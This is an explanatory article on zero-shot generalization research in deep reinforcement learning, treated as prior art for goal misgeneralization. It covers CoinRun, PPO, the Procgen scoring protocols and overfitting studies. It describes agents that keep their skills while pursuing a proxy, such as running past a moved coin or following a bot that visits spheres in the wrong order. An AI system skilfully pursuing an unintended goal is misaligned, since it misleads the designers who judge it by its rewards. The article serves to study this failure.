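# Zero-shot generalization research in deep reinforcement learning as prior art for goal misgeneralization

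## Background: training an agent in some environments and testing it in others

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward for some of the results, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. For a long time, researchers tested these programs in the same environments they had trained them in, often video games, so they learned little about how the programs would perform elsewhere. From about 2018, several groups began to train programs in one set of environments and test them in another. They were studying zero-shot generalization, which is how well a program performs in environments it did not train on, with no further training there.

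Meanwhile, AI safety researchers had come to worry that a program in a new environment might keep the skills it had learned but use them to pursue something its designers had never rewarded. They now call this goal misgeneralization. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), a game character trained to fetch a coin ran past it to the end of the level after the coin was moved. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses this case to explain how an AI system can acquire the wrong goal from a correct reward. Generalization researchers at OpenAI had built the game to study how agents fail in unfamiliar levels, which raises the question of whether they or others in their field had already seen agents pursue the wrong target and, if so, how they interpreted it.

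### How an agent learns to play CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, as a test bed. The character starts at the far left of a level, and the coin is at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. An algorithm generates each level from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. There are 2<sup>32</sup> seeds, so the supply of levels is practically endless. This method of building levels is called procedural generation. The seed fixes the level for a whole attempt and is called that attempt's context.

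At every time step the agent receives an observation, a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character, and picks an action. The game then advances by one step and gives a reward. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) later made CoinRun the first of sixteen games in a suite called Procgen, where the agent always has fifteen actions. In the Procgen version, reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0, so the agent gets no reward for moving right or staying alive and no direct penalty for dying. An episode is one attempt at a level, and it ends when the character takes the coin, dies, or runs out of time (after 1,000 steps in the 2019 version). The total reward in an episode is the return, which in CoinRun can only be 10 or 0.

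The function that turns each observation into the next action is the policy, and it is the thing that training changes. Both OpenAI papers, and the moved-coin experiments after them, used a training method called Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. It works with a network that has two outputs. One, the actor, is the policy itself: it gives a probability for each of the fifteen actions. The other, the critic, predicts how much reward is still to come from the present situation, counting later reward for slightly less:

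$$V(s_t) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, 0.999 in these experiments. According to Cobbe and colleagues, an ideal player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a CoinRun level. A coin reward of 10 is therefore discounted to about 9.5 at the start of the shortest levels and about 6.1 at the start of the longest, which gives the agent a mild incentive to finish quickly.

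Training proceeds in rounds. The current policy plays 256 steps in each of many copies of the game running side by side. At first it acts more or less at random and reaches a coin only by luck, but some levels are easy enough for luck to suffice. For each step, the method then compares the reward that followed with the critic's prediction. The difference, $A_t$, is the advantage of the action taken. If things went better than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely in similar situations, and if they went worse, less likely. PPO adds a brake, so that one lucky round cannot wreck the policy. It adjusts the actor to increase the average of

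$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\ 0.8,\ 1.2)\,A_t\right)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. Once that ratio has moved 20% in the direction the data favour, moving it further gains nothing until the next round. The same round also corrects the critic towards the rewards that actually arrived. Langosco and colleagues ran this for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

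The critic does not affect the choice of moves once training is over. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) pointed out in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, that the actor can therefore choose moves that the critic rates as poor. In principle, the actor and critic can learn to track different things.

PPO strengthens whatever led to the moves that came before a reward, but it does not show the network what the reward was for. In ordinary CoinRun the coin always lies at the right-hand end, so a network that heads for the coin and a network that heads for the end of the level make much the same moves and earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues call what the reward paid for the intended objective, and what the agent's behaviour appears to aim at the behavioural objective. Reaching the end of the level is a proxy, meaning that it coincides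 with reward in training but may not do so later. The reward itself is correct, since the agent gets it exactly when it takes the coin. This distinguishes goal misgeneralization from the more familiar problem of a badly written reward, where an agent scores well by doing something its designers did not want.

### Testing without further training

Cobbe and colleagues trained the agent on levels generated from one set of seeds and tested it on levels generated from others. The test was "zero-shot", meaning that the network did not change during it. An earlier benchmark based on the *Sonic* games, from Nichol and colleagues in 2018, was less strict and allowed an agent up to a million steps of extra training on the test levels. The agents in the moved-coin experiments had fixed networks during testing and no memory, so the same picture always produced the same probabilities over actions. They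 therefore could not notice partway through a test that their learned behavior had stopped earning reward.

In the 2019 study, the training and test levels came from the same generator, so the test was in-distribution. The test levels had new platforms and obstacles, but the coin stayed where it had always been. An agent that has learned only to run right and dodge obstacles can pass every in-distribution test in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues made their test out-of-distribution by changing the generator to put the coin in a random place the character could reach. They kept to the zero-shot rule in all but one experiment, where they mixed some moved-coin levels into training to see how many it took to change the result.

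Two agents can both get a return of 0 on a level they have never seen, but for different reasons. One misjudges a jump, falls into a pit and dies. The other clears every jump, dodges every enemy, passes the coin without collecting it and stops at the far wall. The first is a capability failure. The agent's skill did not carry over to the new level, so its behaviour there gives little evidence of where it was heading. The second agent kept its skill but used it to go to the wrong place, and only this kind of failure is goal misgeneralization.

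The same agent can show a capability failure or goal misgeneralization, depending on how its environment changes. In conference slides on their paper, Langosco and colleagues produce a capability failure in CoinRun by altering the contrast of the image the agent sees. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a three-dimensional world where an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. The agent did not know the order at the start, and it trained alongside a bot that always went in the right order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left the view alone and swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the bot past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties. An agent that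 stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Safety researchers care about the distinction because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one with no skill. This difference does not show up in CoinRun, which has no negative rewards. Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as a strict subset of generalization failures, but whether they draw the boundary of that subset soundly is disputed.

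### What Langosco and colleagues claimed to be first at

Langosco and colleagues word their claim to novelty differently in different places. In the preprint, they say that they provide "the first empirical demonstrations" of goal misgeneralization. The abstract on the proceedings web page of the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) instead has "the first explicit empirical demonstrations". The word "explicit" seems to be left over from *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an abstract by Langosco and Sharkey listed for ICML 2021, which uses the same phrase. The abstract inside the published paper omits "explicit". The body of the paper adds that the problem "has not been the focus of any previous academic work".

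These three claims differ in strength. A single earlier experiment would refute "first empirical demonstrations" if its agent had kept its skills and pursued the wrong goal, even if nobody remarked on it. It would refute the version with "explicit" only if the researchers had also identified the behaviour as a distinct kind of failure. Only an earlier study mainly about this failure would refute the sentence about focus, which is a much harder condition to meet.

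Langosco and colleagues claimed less credit for the idea of goal misgeneralization than for their experiments. Safety researchers had discussed the idea at length since 2019, and the paper credits two of its set-ups to posts on an alignment research forum: the maze with cheese always in one corner came from Evan Hubinger, and the game of keys and chests came from Matthew Barnett. It also cites 2010 work by Singh and colleagues, who had noted that an agent with limited experience often collects more of the true reward when it trains on a proxy reward. In an earlier version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues conceded that people who work with deep reinforcement learning "may generally be aware that this type of failure is possible", but they thought it had received little discussion as a separate problem.

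Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the Procgen paper, commented under the post by jbkjr and Langosco. He agreed that the CoinRun agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, and raised several technical points about how they had analysed its network. He did not mention having seen the behaviour before. Hilton did not object, although he was well placed to as a builder of the benchmark, but a single forum comment is only weak evidence.

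In 2021 the group called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure". For the 2022 version they adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, whose own paper was still forthcoming.

### Three questions for earlier studies

The older literature describes many agents that did badly in new levels, but most of these failures provide no evidence about the agents' goals. Three questions help to sort them.

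We cannot tell from average return whether an agent kept its skill but steered toward something unrewarded, as the pit and wall examples show. The evidence has to be a description of what the agent did, a video, a count of where episodes ended, or a test designed to separate the target from its proxy. Some failures only look like goal misgeneralization. An agent that has memorized a sequence of moves for particular levels may also run confidently in the wrong direction, but Langosco and colleagues count this as a lack of robust capability because the moves stop working when the level changes.

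Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that must hold for goal misgeneralization to occur. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in a new environment, and some proxy must be correlated with reward in training but not in the test. Even then, the agent might learn the intended objective. They argue that whether it learns the objective or the proxy depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to prefer one of several solutions that fit the training data equally well. Earlier researchers understood this mechanism, whatever words they used, if they traced an agent's odd behaviour to a feature that had always accompanied the reward. Those who only reported the behaviour had not identified its cause.

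An earlier study may have attributed the behaviour to overfitting or a failure of transfer, and then looked for a remedy. Its experiment would still count against the claim to the first demonstration, but not against the claim to the first *explicit* one. The label also matters because a safety researcher looking for wrong goals has little reason to open a paper on overfitting.

The cut-off for prior art is May 2021, when the first preprint appeared. Kirk and colleagues' survey of generalisation in deep reinforcement learning, which Langosco and colleagues cite, came out that November. It is therefore too late to be prior art, but readers can use it to find studies that are.

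## How zero-shot generalization is scored, and what the score leaves out

Researchers who study zero-shot generalization usually reduce an agent's performance to one or two averages. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts the definitions behind these averages into a common notation. The central idea, the contextual Markov decision process, dates to 2015 work by Hallak and colleagues, years before the goal misgeneralization experiments that moved the coin in CoinRun.

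### Contexts

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of one environment. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action (the dynamics), a reward function, and a distribution of starting states. When the agent sees only part of the state, as in CoinRun, it also needs an observation function, which determines what the agent sees in each state.

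A contextual Markov decision process describes a family of environments using a context, $c$, which the simulator draws from a distribution $p(c)$ at the start of each episode and keeps fixed until the episode ends. In the version that Kirk and colleagues use, the context can affect everything except the set of actions. In one of their examples, a self-driving car, a new city changes the starting state, a different road surface changes the dynamics, darkness changes the observation, and a new destination changes the reward.

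Each Procgen game is one such family, and the seed is the context. Kirk and colleagues list Procgen as a benchmark that varies the starting state and the observation, but not the dynamics or the reward. Moving the coin would not add reward variation, because the reward function would still give 10 for touching the coin and only the coin's starting position would change. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the position of a goal in the same way. Their agent moves through a grid of four rooms, and the context consists of the agent's starting position and direction, the positions of the doorways and the position of the goal, all of which are visible in the starting state.

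### Return and gap

To set up a test, a researcher chooses a set of training contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$, and a set of test contexts, $C_{\text{test}}$. The agent may practise only in the training contexts, for a limited number of steps. The score of a policy $\pi$ on a set of contexts $C$ is its expected return there:

$$R(\pi, C) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid C)}\left[\text{return of } \pi \text{ in context } c\right]$$

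In practice this is the average return over many episodes. The aim is to make $R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$ as high as possible. In the Procgen protocol that Kirk and colleagues describe, the agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 seeds, and the test draws on all the seeds. Many papers also report the generalization gap:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, had already defined the gap in nearly the same way, as the average reward over a sample of training environments minus the average over the full distribution the sample came from. Their definition covers only in-distribution tests. Kirk and colleagues' formula doesn't restrict the test set this way, so it also applies to tests where the coins have been moved.

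A policy that picks actions at random has a generalization gap close to zero, because it does about equally badly everywhere. The gap can also mislead if the test levels are easier than the training levels, or if the rewards in the two sets are not comparable. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging algorithms by their test return first. They would use the gap to separate algorithms with similar test returns, or when a user cares more about avoiding a surprise than about the highest average return.

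*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) shows that a small generalization gap doesn't imply good performance. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games, tested them on 100 others, and ran a random player on the same levels. After 8 million steps, the CoinRun agents had a gap of only 0.02, but their test return was 5.72, compared with 3.28 for the random player. A CoinRun episode returns either 10 or 0, so the trained agents reached the coin in about 57% of attempts and the random player in about 33%. In Heist, agents trained for 25 million steps scored 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on test levels, where the random player scored 3.15.

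Keshari also found that the score depends on whether the tester draws each move at random according to the network's probabilities or always takes the most probable move. In the game Miner, the same networks scored 5.93 with the first method and 0.60 with the second, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari is an independent researcher working alone, and most of the agents were weak because they trained briefly, so these scores are better evidence about poorly trained agents than about the strongest ones. But Keshari's proposed remedy, reporting the random player's score beside the gap, takes only minutes of computing.

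### Choosing the test contexts

When a researcher can choose only the seed, there are few ways to split the contexts. The training set can be one level, a small sample of levels, or all levels except a few held back for testing. In every case, the training and test levels come from the same generator.

Researchers have more choice over what a test measures when they control what the context changes. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use a simulator in which they can set the length of a pendulum or the weight of a walking robot's body. The test measures interpolation if every test value lies within the range of the training values, and extrapolation if every test value lies outside it.

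When two or more factors vary, an agent can also be tested on combinations of values that it met only separately in training, which Kirk and colleagues' survey calls combinatorial interpolation. In their example, an agent trains in some worlds where friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and in others where gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The agent has then met low friction and low gravity, but never together. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way cannot learn that the two factors vary independently, which makes every kind of generalization harder.

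The positions of the coin and the right-hand end are a pair of this kind, and they are even more closely linked. CoinRun levels differ in length, so both positions vary from level to level, but always together. The table applies the survey's categories to both cases.

| Type of test | Friction and gravity | Coin and end of level |
|---|---|---|
| Within the training set's range | Friction 0.5, gravity 1 | New level, coin at the end |
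| Unseen combination of familiar values | Friction 0.5, gravity 0.5 | Long level, coin where a shorter level would end |
| Extrapolation | Friction 1.1, gravity 1.5 | Level longer than any in training |

The survey's definition of combinatorial interpolation is not entirely consistent. The verbal definition covers values that the agent has met separately but not in combination, while the geometric one covers contexts inside the convex hull of the training set, which is the smallest shape without dents that encloses it. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 fits the verbal definition but lies outside the convex hull, which is a triangle with one edge along the line where friction and gravity add up to 1.5. The moved coin has the same problem. If we plot the coin's position against the position of the level's end, the training levels lie on a straight line. The convex hull of a line is the line itself,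 so every moved coin is extrapolation by the geometric definition. Kirk and colleagues did not expect standard methods to do well at extrapolation, so on either reading they would have had reason to predict a poor score on moved-coin levels, but they could not have learned from the score what the agent was doing instead.

An agent in ordinary CoinRun cannot make up for this by exploring more. Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if some sequence of actions could lead to it during training. They found that agents that explored more did better in test tasks that started from reachable states and, in their grid, in similar tasks that started from unreachable ones. No action in CoinRun moves the coin, so a level with the coin halfway along is unreachable however the agent explores.

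The contextual formalism can therefore describe the moved-coin test if the context includes the coin's position and the training contexts are only those with the coin at the end of the level. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later wrote out the problem in full in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their main addition was a second reward function, for the proxy. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that earns the most proxy reward also earns the most true reward, and distinguishing if some policy that earns the most proxy reward falls short on the true reward by more than a set margin. Ordinary CoinRun levels are non-distinguishing, because a character that reaches the end also takes the coin.

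Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this to prove that a good training score cannot rule out the wrong goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose training accepts any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one accepted policy maximizes the proxy reward after deployment but does badly on the true reward in the distinguishing levels there. In ordinary CoinRun, $\alpha$ is zero, so the condition always holds. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on inductive bias, which they do not model.

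### Two agents with the same score

In an invented example, two agents each average 9.5 on their training levels. A researcher tests both on 100 new levels, where the coin is worth 10 points and placed at random. Agent A collects 40 coins and dies 60 times, because it cannot handle unfamiliar layouts. Agent B collects the 40 coins that happen to lie on its path, runs past 55 others to the end of the level, and dies 5 times. The researcher then puts the coin back at the right-hand end of the same 100 levels and repeats the test.

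| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Moved coin: takes the coin | 40 | 40 |
| Moved coin: runs past it to the end | 0 | 55 |
| Moved coin: dies | 60 | 5 |
| Moved coin: average return | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Moved coin: generalization gap | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Coin at the end: average return | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| Coin at the end: generalization gap | 5.5 | 0 |

On the moved-coin levels, the two agents have the same return and the same gap. Agent A shows a capability failure and agent B shows goal misgeneralization, but only the counts of how episodes ended reveal the difference. On the ordinary levels, agent B finds the coin at the end 95 times out of 100, so its gap there is zero.

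The two tests together separate A from B, since A scores 4.0 on both and B on only one, but they do not identify goal misgeneralization. Suppose a third agent, C, plays ordinary levels as well as B but often stops moving when it sees a coin in an unfamiliar place. C could also score 9.5 with the coin at the end and 4.0 with the coin moved. C loses its skill when the coin is moved and B does not, but returns alone would not distinguish them, even on two well-chosen tests.

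### The Principle of Unchanged Optimality

Agent B's low return on the moved-coin levels counts against it only if some policy could have done well on both kinds of level. Irpan and Song's Principle of Unchanged Optimality requires a good benchmark to have at least one policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Designers of image classifiers can take the equivalent for granted, because changing a picture's brightness doesn't change whether it shows a dog. In reinforcement learning, changing the environment can change the best action.

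They illustrate this with simulated robots. Suppose the training and test environments differ in the strength of gravity, and the robot's policy receives only the current position and velocity of each joint. The best movement depends on the strength of gravity, which the policy cannot work out because a single reading does not reveal acceleration. No policy of this kind can be optimal under both strong and weak gravity, and the one with the highest average reward over all the environments will be a compromise. The agent's low test score is then due to missing information as well as whatever it failed to learn.

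A benchmark can satisfy the principle by supplying the missing information. For example, the designer can add the strength of gravity to the observation, or include recent history so that the policy can infer gravity from how its body moves. This makes a good policy possible, but training may still not find it. Ndir and colleagues measured total reward over the course of training. With a simulated car whose engine power varied, the agent that received the power setting scored 1,104,599, and the agent that did not scored 1,722. With a four-legged robot whose body weight varied, the agent that received the weight did worse, scoring −20,673 against 57,552.

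The moved-coin test satisfies the principle only roughly, because the agent has no memory and sees only part of the level at a time. Still, a policy that takes the coin when it is in view and otherwise heads right would do about as well as possible on ordinary levels and well on most moved-coin levels. A test that made coins worthless and crates worth 10 points, with nothing on the screen to show the change, would violate the principle completely. An agent that kept collecting coins in that test would have done nothing wrong given what it could know.

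Irpan and Song noted that even when the principle holds, a policy that earns the most reward in training need not earn the most over the full distribution. They saw the practical problem as finding algorithms and architectures that are more likely to learn a policy that does both. Langosco and colleagues later made much the same point about inductive bias when discussing goal misgeneralization. But Irpan and Song were thinking about memorization and set out-of-distribution tests aside, and they did not consider that a policy that fails the wider test might be skilfully pursuing a different goal.

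### What the benchmarks could vary

Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments for testing zero-shot generalization. Most of them vary more than one thing, so the same environment can be counted under several types of variation.

| What varies between contexts | Environments (of 55) | Environments that vary only this |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 42 | 9 |
| Observation | 29 | 10 |
| Reward | 20 | 0 |
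| Dynamics | 19 | 1 |

They explain the pattern partly by convenience, since it is easier to redecorate or rearrange a simulated world than to build one with adjustable physics. Varying the reward is harder for another reason. Under the Principle of Unchanged Optimality, if the goal changes between episodes, the designer has to find a way to tell the agent the current goal.

More benchmarks with reward variation would not necessarily have exposed the CoinRun agent, because being told the goal in every episode is a different problem from working out a single fixed goal from ambiguous rewards. To catch agent B, a researcher needs to be able to move the coin and leave everything else alone, so the survey's objection to seed-only generators is more relevant. In 21 of the 55 environments, an algorithm generates levels from a seed, and in many of these the researcher controls nothing else. Kirk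 and colleagues say that measuring generalization along one particular factor in a purely seed-based environment is "impossible without significant effort", because someone has to label the generated levels or take the generator apart. Langosco and colleagues had to change CoinRun's generator because no seed of the original game moves the coin away from the end.

Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that combine both approaches, such as MiniHack, where the researcher can specify any part of a level and the generator fills in the rest. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, applied the idea to Procgen. They made more than 200 settings adjustable across all sixteen games, including the size of the map, how the character jumps, and the reward for finishing a level. They acknowledge that they provide no standard tests for these settings, so each researcher still has to decide which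 factors to separate.

In their survey, Kirk and colleagues also object to summing up an agent in a single number. They recommend reporting performance on several test sets, each for a different kind of generalization, and plotting the results side by side. They suggest dividing the test sets by what varies and by whether the agent has to interpolate or extrapolate. This would have helped with agents A and B if one of the test sets had separated the coin from the end of the level, but someone would have had to suspect that link beforehand to include such a test set.

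### Scoring in 2025 and 2026

Some recent benchmarks follow this advice. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tests robot-control models that take in camera images and written instructions. It pairs in-distribution with out-of-distribution tasks in six areas of ability and reports a score for each kind of task, plus an overall score. The pairs help show which kind of change causes a robot to fail. However, the scores are based on success rates, which do not distinguish a robot that drops an object from one that competently carries it to the wrong place.

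*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) measured this gap in language models. It found a large gap between familiar and unseen test problems for models that learned from worked examples, and almost none for models that learned by reinforcement learning. Both groups had improved on the untrained model, which was checked to rule out the possibility that the untrained model had already seen the test problems. The paper concludes that unseen problems alone are no longer a sufficient test of generalization for models trained by reinforcement learning. Although the setting differs from games, the difficulty resembles agent B's, because a gap near zero on new problems of a familiar kind doesn't show how a model will behave on problems of a different kind.

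Elsewhere, practice has changed little. Keshari examined the code behind twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven test agents on levels held back from training, and in nine of those the programmers never explicitly set how the agent should choose its actions during the test. The audit covers only released code, and Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) describes current practice as running agents in many unseen environments and counting successes, which does not show which of an agent's actions caused a failure.

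Subramanian and colleagues propose a second measurement. For tasks in which an agent must reach a goal without entering an unsafe area, they train a neural network on successful examples to output a number for each situation. The number should fall steadily as the agent approaches the goal, be at least zero in safe places, and be negative in unsafe ones. They run a new agent on unseen tasks and count the steps at which these conditions fail. Agents with fewer violations also solved more of the test tasks.

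In principle, this method could separate agent A from agent B. Agent A would mostly violate the safety condition, while agent B would mostly violate the progress condition, starting around when it passed the coin. But Subramanian and colleagues combine all the violations into a single percentage, so a skilled agent heading for the wrong place and a clumsy one that dies could again receive the same score.

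## Overfitting to training levels in CoinRun and Procgen

An agent trained on only a few levels can overfit, meaning that it memorizes those levels and fails on new ones. Between 2018 and 2020, when OpenAI built CoinRun and Procgen, overfitting was the usual explanation for an agent that did badly in new levels. Papers could easily have described a skilled agent with the wrong goal as overfitting too.

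### How an agent memorizes levels

The crudest way to overfit is to store a list of moves. Many Atari games respond identically to identical moves, and an algorithm called Brute exploited this by searching for high-scoring sequences without looking at the screen. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) reports that Brute beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 Atari games. A list of moves fails as soon as something unexpected happens, so researchers began adding small disturbances to their tests. With "sticky actions", for example, the game sometimes ignores the chosen move and repeats the previous one.

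A neural network can memorize levels and still recover from small disturbances. It chooses a move from each picture, and the arrangement of platforms and scenery is often enough to tell one level from another. If the agent plays the same level thousands of times, training can strengthen the right move for each picture without the network ever learning a rule such as "jump when there is a pit ahead". Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a "soft" lookup table, in which slightly altered pictures still produce the right move.

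An agent trained on a small set of levels repeats each one many times. In the main CoinRun experiment, an agent with an unlimited supply of levels met about two million of them in 256 million steps. With the same number of attempts, an agent would play each level about 20,000 times in a set of 100, and about 125 times in a set of 16,000. Each added level gives the network more to memorize, but one rule about pits covers them all, so adding levels makes memorizing harder compared with learning the rule.

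### Mazes with ordinary and scrambled rewards

Zhang and colleagues measured overfitting in grid mazes. Each maze held two objects worth +1, two worth −1, and a key worth 0.1 that ended the episode. An agent that had not taken the key after 200 steps lost a point, and walking into a wall cost 0.01. The best possible total was 2.1. The easiest mazes were empty 9-by-9 rooms, and the hardest were 13 by 13 with winding corridors. The agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, while a separate copy of the current network played unseen mazes without learning from them.

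In a second version, each object's reward had an even chance of changing sign in each training maze, and the change was permanent. A bomb could be worth +1 in one maze and −1 in another, so an agent could score well only by memorizing individual mazes. The test mazes kept the ordinary rewards. The table gives the results for the easiest mazes, averaged over the three runs that did best in training.

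| Training mazes | Ordinary rewards: training | Ordinary rewards: test | Scrambled rewards: training | Scrambled rewards: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary rewards, every group of agents scored perfectly in training, but their test scores ranged from very poor to perfect. The networks also memorized 1,000 mazes with scrambled rewards almost completely, and still earned more than half of the available reward when trained on 10,000.

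Sticky actions and random starting positions, two common ways of adding randomness, did not reveal which agents had memorized their training mazes. When Zhang and colleagues retested agents on those mazes with either change, even agents that had failed on new mazes scored high. Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers need to test agents on levels separate from the training levels, even when the game contains randomness.

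Zhang and colleagues also compared two types of network. A convolutional network processes every patch of an image in the same way, so it tends to treat an object alike wherever it appears. A fully connected network has no such tendency. After training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, both scored 2.1 on those mazes, but on new ones the convolutional network scored 2.0 and the fully connected network 1.6. They attributed the difference to inductive bias, because an object's value in the ordinary mazes doesn't depend on its position. Four years later, Langosco and colleagues used the same mechanism to explain why an agent might learn a proxy. In the mazes, however, the less suitable solution was partial memorization of the training levels.

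Another 2018 study, by Farebrother and colleagues, tested agents on the alternative modes of Atari 2600 games, which are variants of the same game. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the study argued that regularization, a family of techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, had been neglected because agents were usually tested in the environments they had trained in. It found that two of these techniques, dropout and L2 regularization, helped agents learn features that generalized better.

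### The CoinRun study

Cobbe and colleagues made the same kind of measurement in CoinRun, a game that requires timing and obstacle avoidance. They trained agents on eight sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and on a ninth, unlimited set. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets and scored each final agent by the percentage of 10,000 attempts in which it took the coin.

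They ran the whole experiment with two convolutional networks, a three-layer one from earlier Atari work and the deeper IMPALA-CNN.

| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: test | IMPALA-CNN: training | IMPALA-CNN: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
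| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues describe the small network's overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. The gap between its training and test scores narrowed partly because its training score fell by about ten points as the training sets grew. The deeper network's training score stayed near 98, and its test score rose to within two points of that at 4,000 levels. A larger version, with five blocks of layers instead of three and twice as many channels per layer, did better still. Beyond that size, the gains shrank and training became slow.

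They then fixed the training set at 500 levels, where the IMPALA-CNN's gap was about 19 points, and tried several standard remedies:

- L2 regularization, also known as weight decay, penalizes large weights. The best setting of the penalty was 10<sup>−4</sup>.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. It helped less than L2, and worked best when it switched off a tenth of the units.
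- Data augmentation alters the pictures. Here it covered parts of each one with randomly coloured rectangles.
- Batch normalization rescales the signals between the network's layers.
- Added randomness either replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones or gave it a bonus for keeping its choice of moves varied.

Data augmentation, batch normalization, L2 regularization and added randomness all raised the test score, and added randomness raised it most. Combining the first three raised it only slightly more than the best of them alone, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a hint that the three techniques might address similar causes.

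The remedies make it harder for a network to recognize particular levels or to rely on recognizing them, but none of them changes where the coin is. If anything, the coloured rectangles might favour an agent that ignores the coin, because running right still earns the reward when a rectangle covers the coin.

The study also tested agents on RandomMazes, where they needed far more training levels to generalize than in CoinRun. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of them and 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes. A third game, CoinRun-Platforms, scattered several coins at random over a larger level, and the agent had to explore and sometimes turn back to collect them all. Agents trained on 100 levels for two billion steps scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With unlimited training levels, they scored about 16 on both training and new levels.

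CoinRun-Platforms bears on the question of priority because in 2019 the designers of CoinRun already had a sister game in which running to the right-hand end was a poor strategy. But they used it to test whether overfitting also occurred in a harder game that required memory, and they trained new agents on it from scratch. Testing an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun in a level with scattered coins would have come close to the moved-coin experiment.

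### Procgen

Procgen extended the design to sixteen games with a common protocol. On the hard setting, an agent trains with PPO for 200 million steps on 500 levels of one game and is then tested on levels drawn from all those the generator can produce. Training takes about 24 hours per game on a GPU. The easy setting uses 200 levels and 25 million steps and takes about three hours. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels because that is roughly where agents begin to generalize.

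To average across games with different scoring, they rescale each return $R$:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

The upper constant used to normalize return is the best achievable return, or an estimate of it. The lower constant is the return of an agent trained without being able to see the game. In CoinRun the constants are 5 and 10, so an agent that takes the coin in 80% of its attempts has a return of 8 and a normalized return of (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6.

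Baseline agents overfitted strongly in most of the games. In a few, the gap between training and test scores was small only because the agents also did badly on the training levels. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels, agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap. In many games, the training score also rose as the set grew past a certain size, whereas in other areas of machine learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit perfectly. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to teach skills that the hard ones need.

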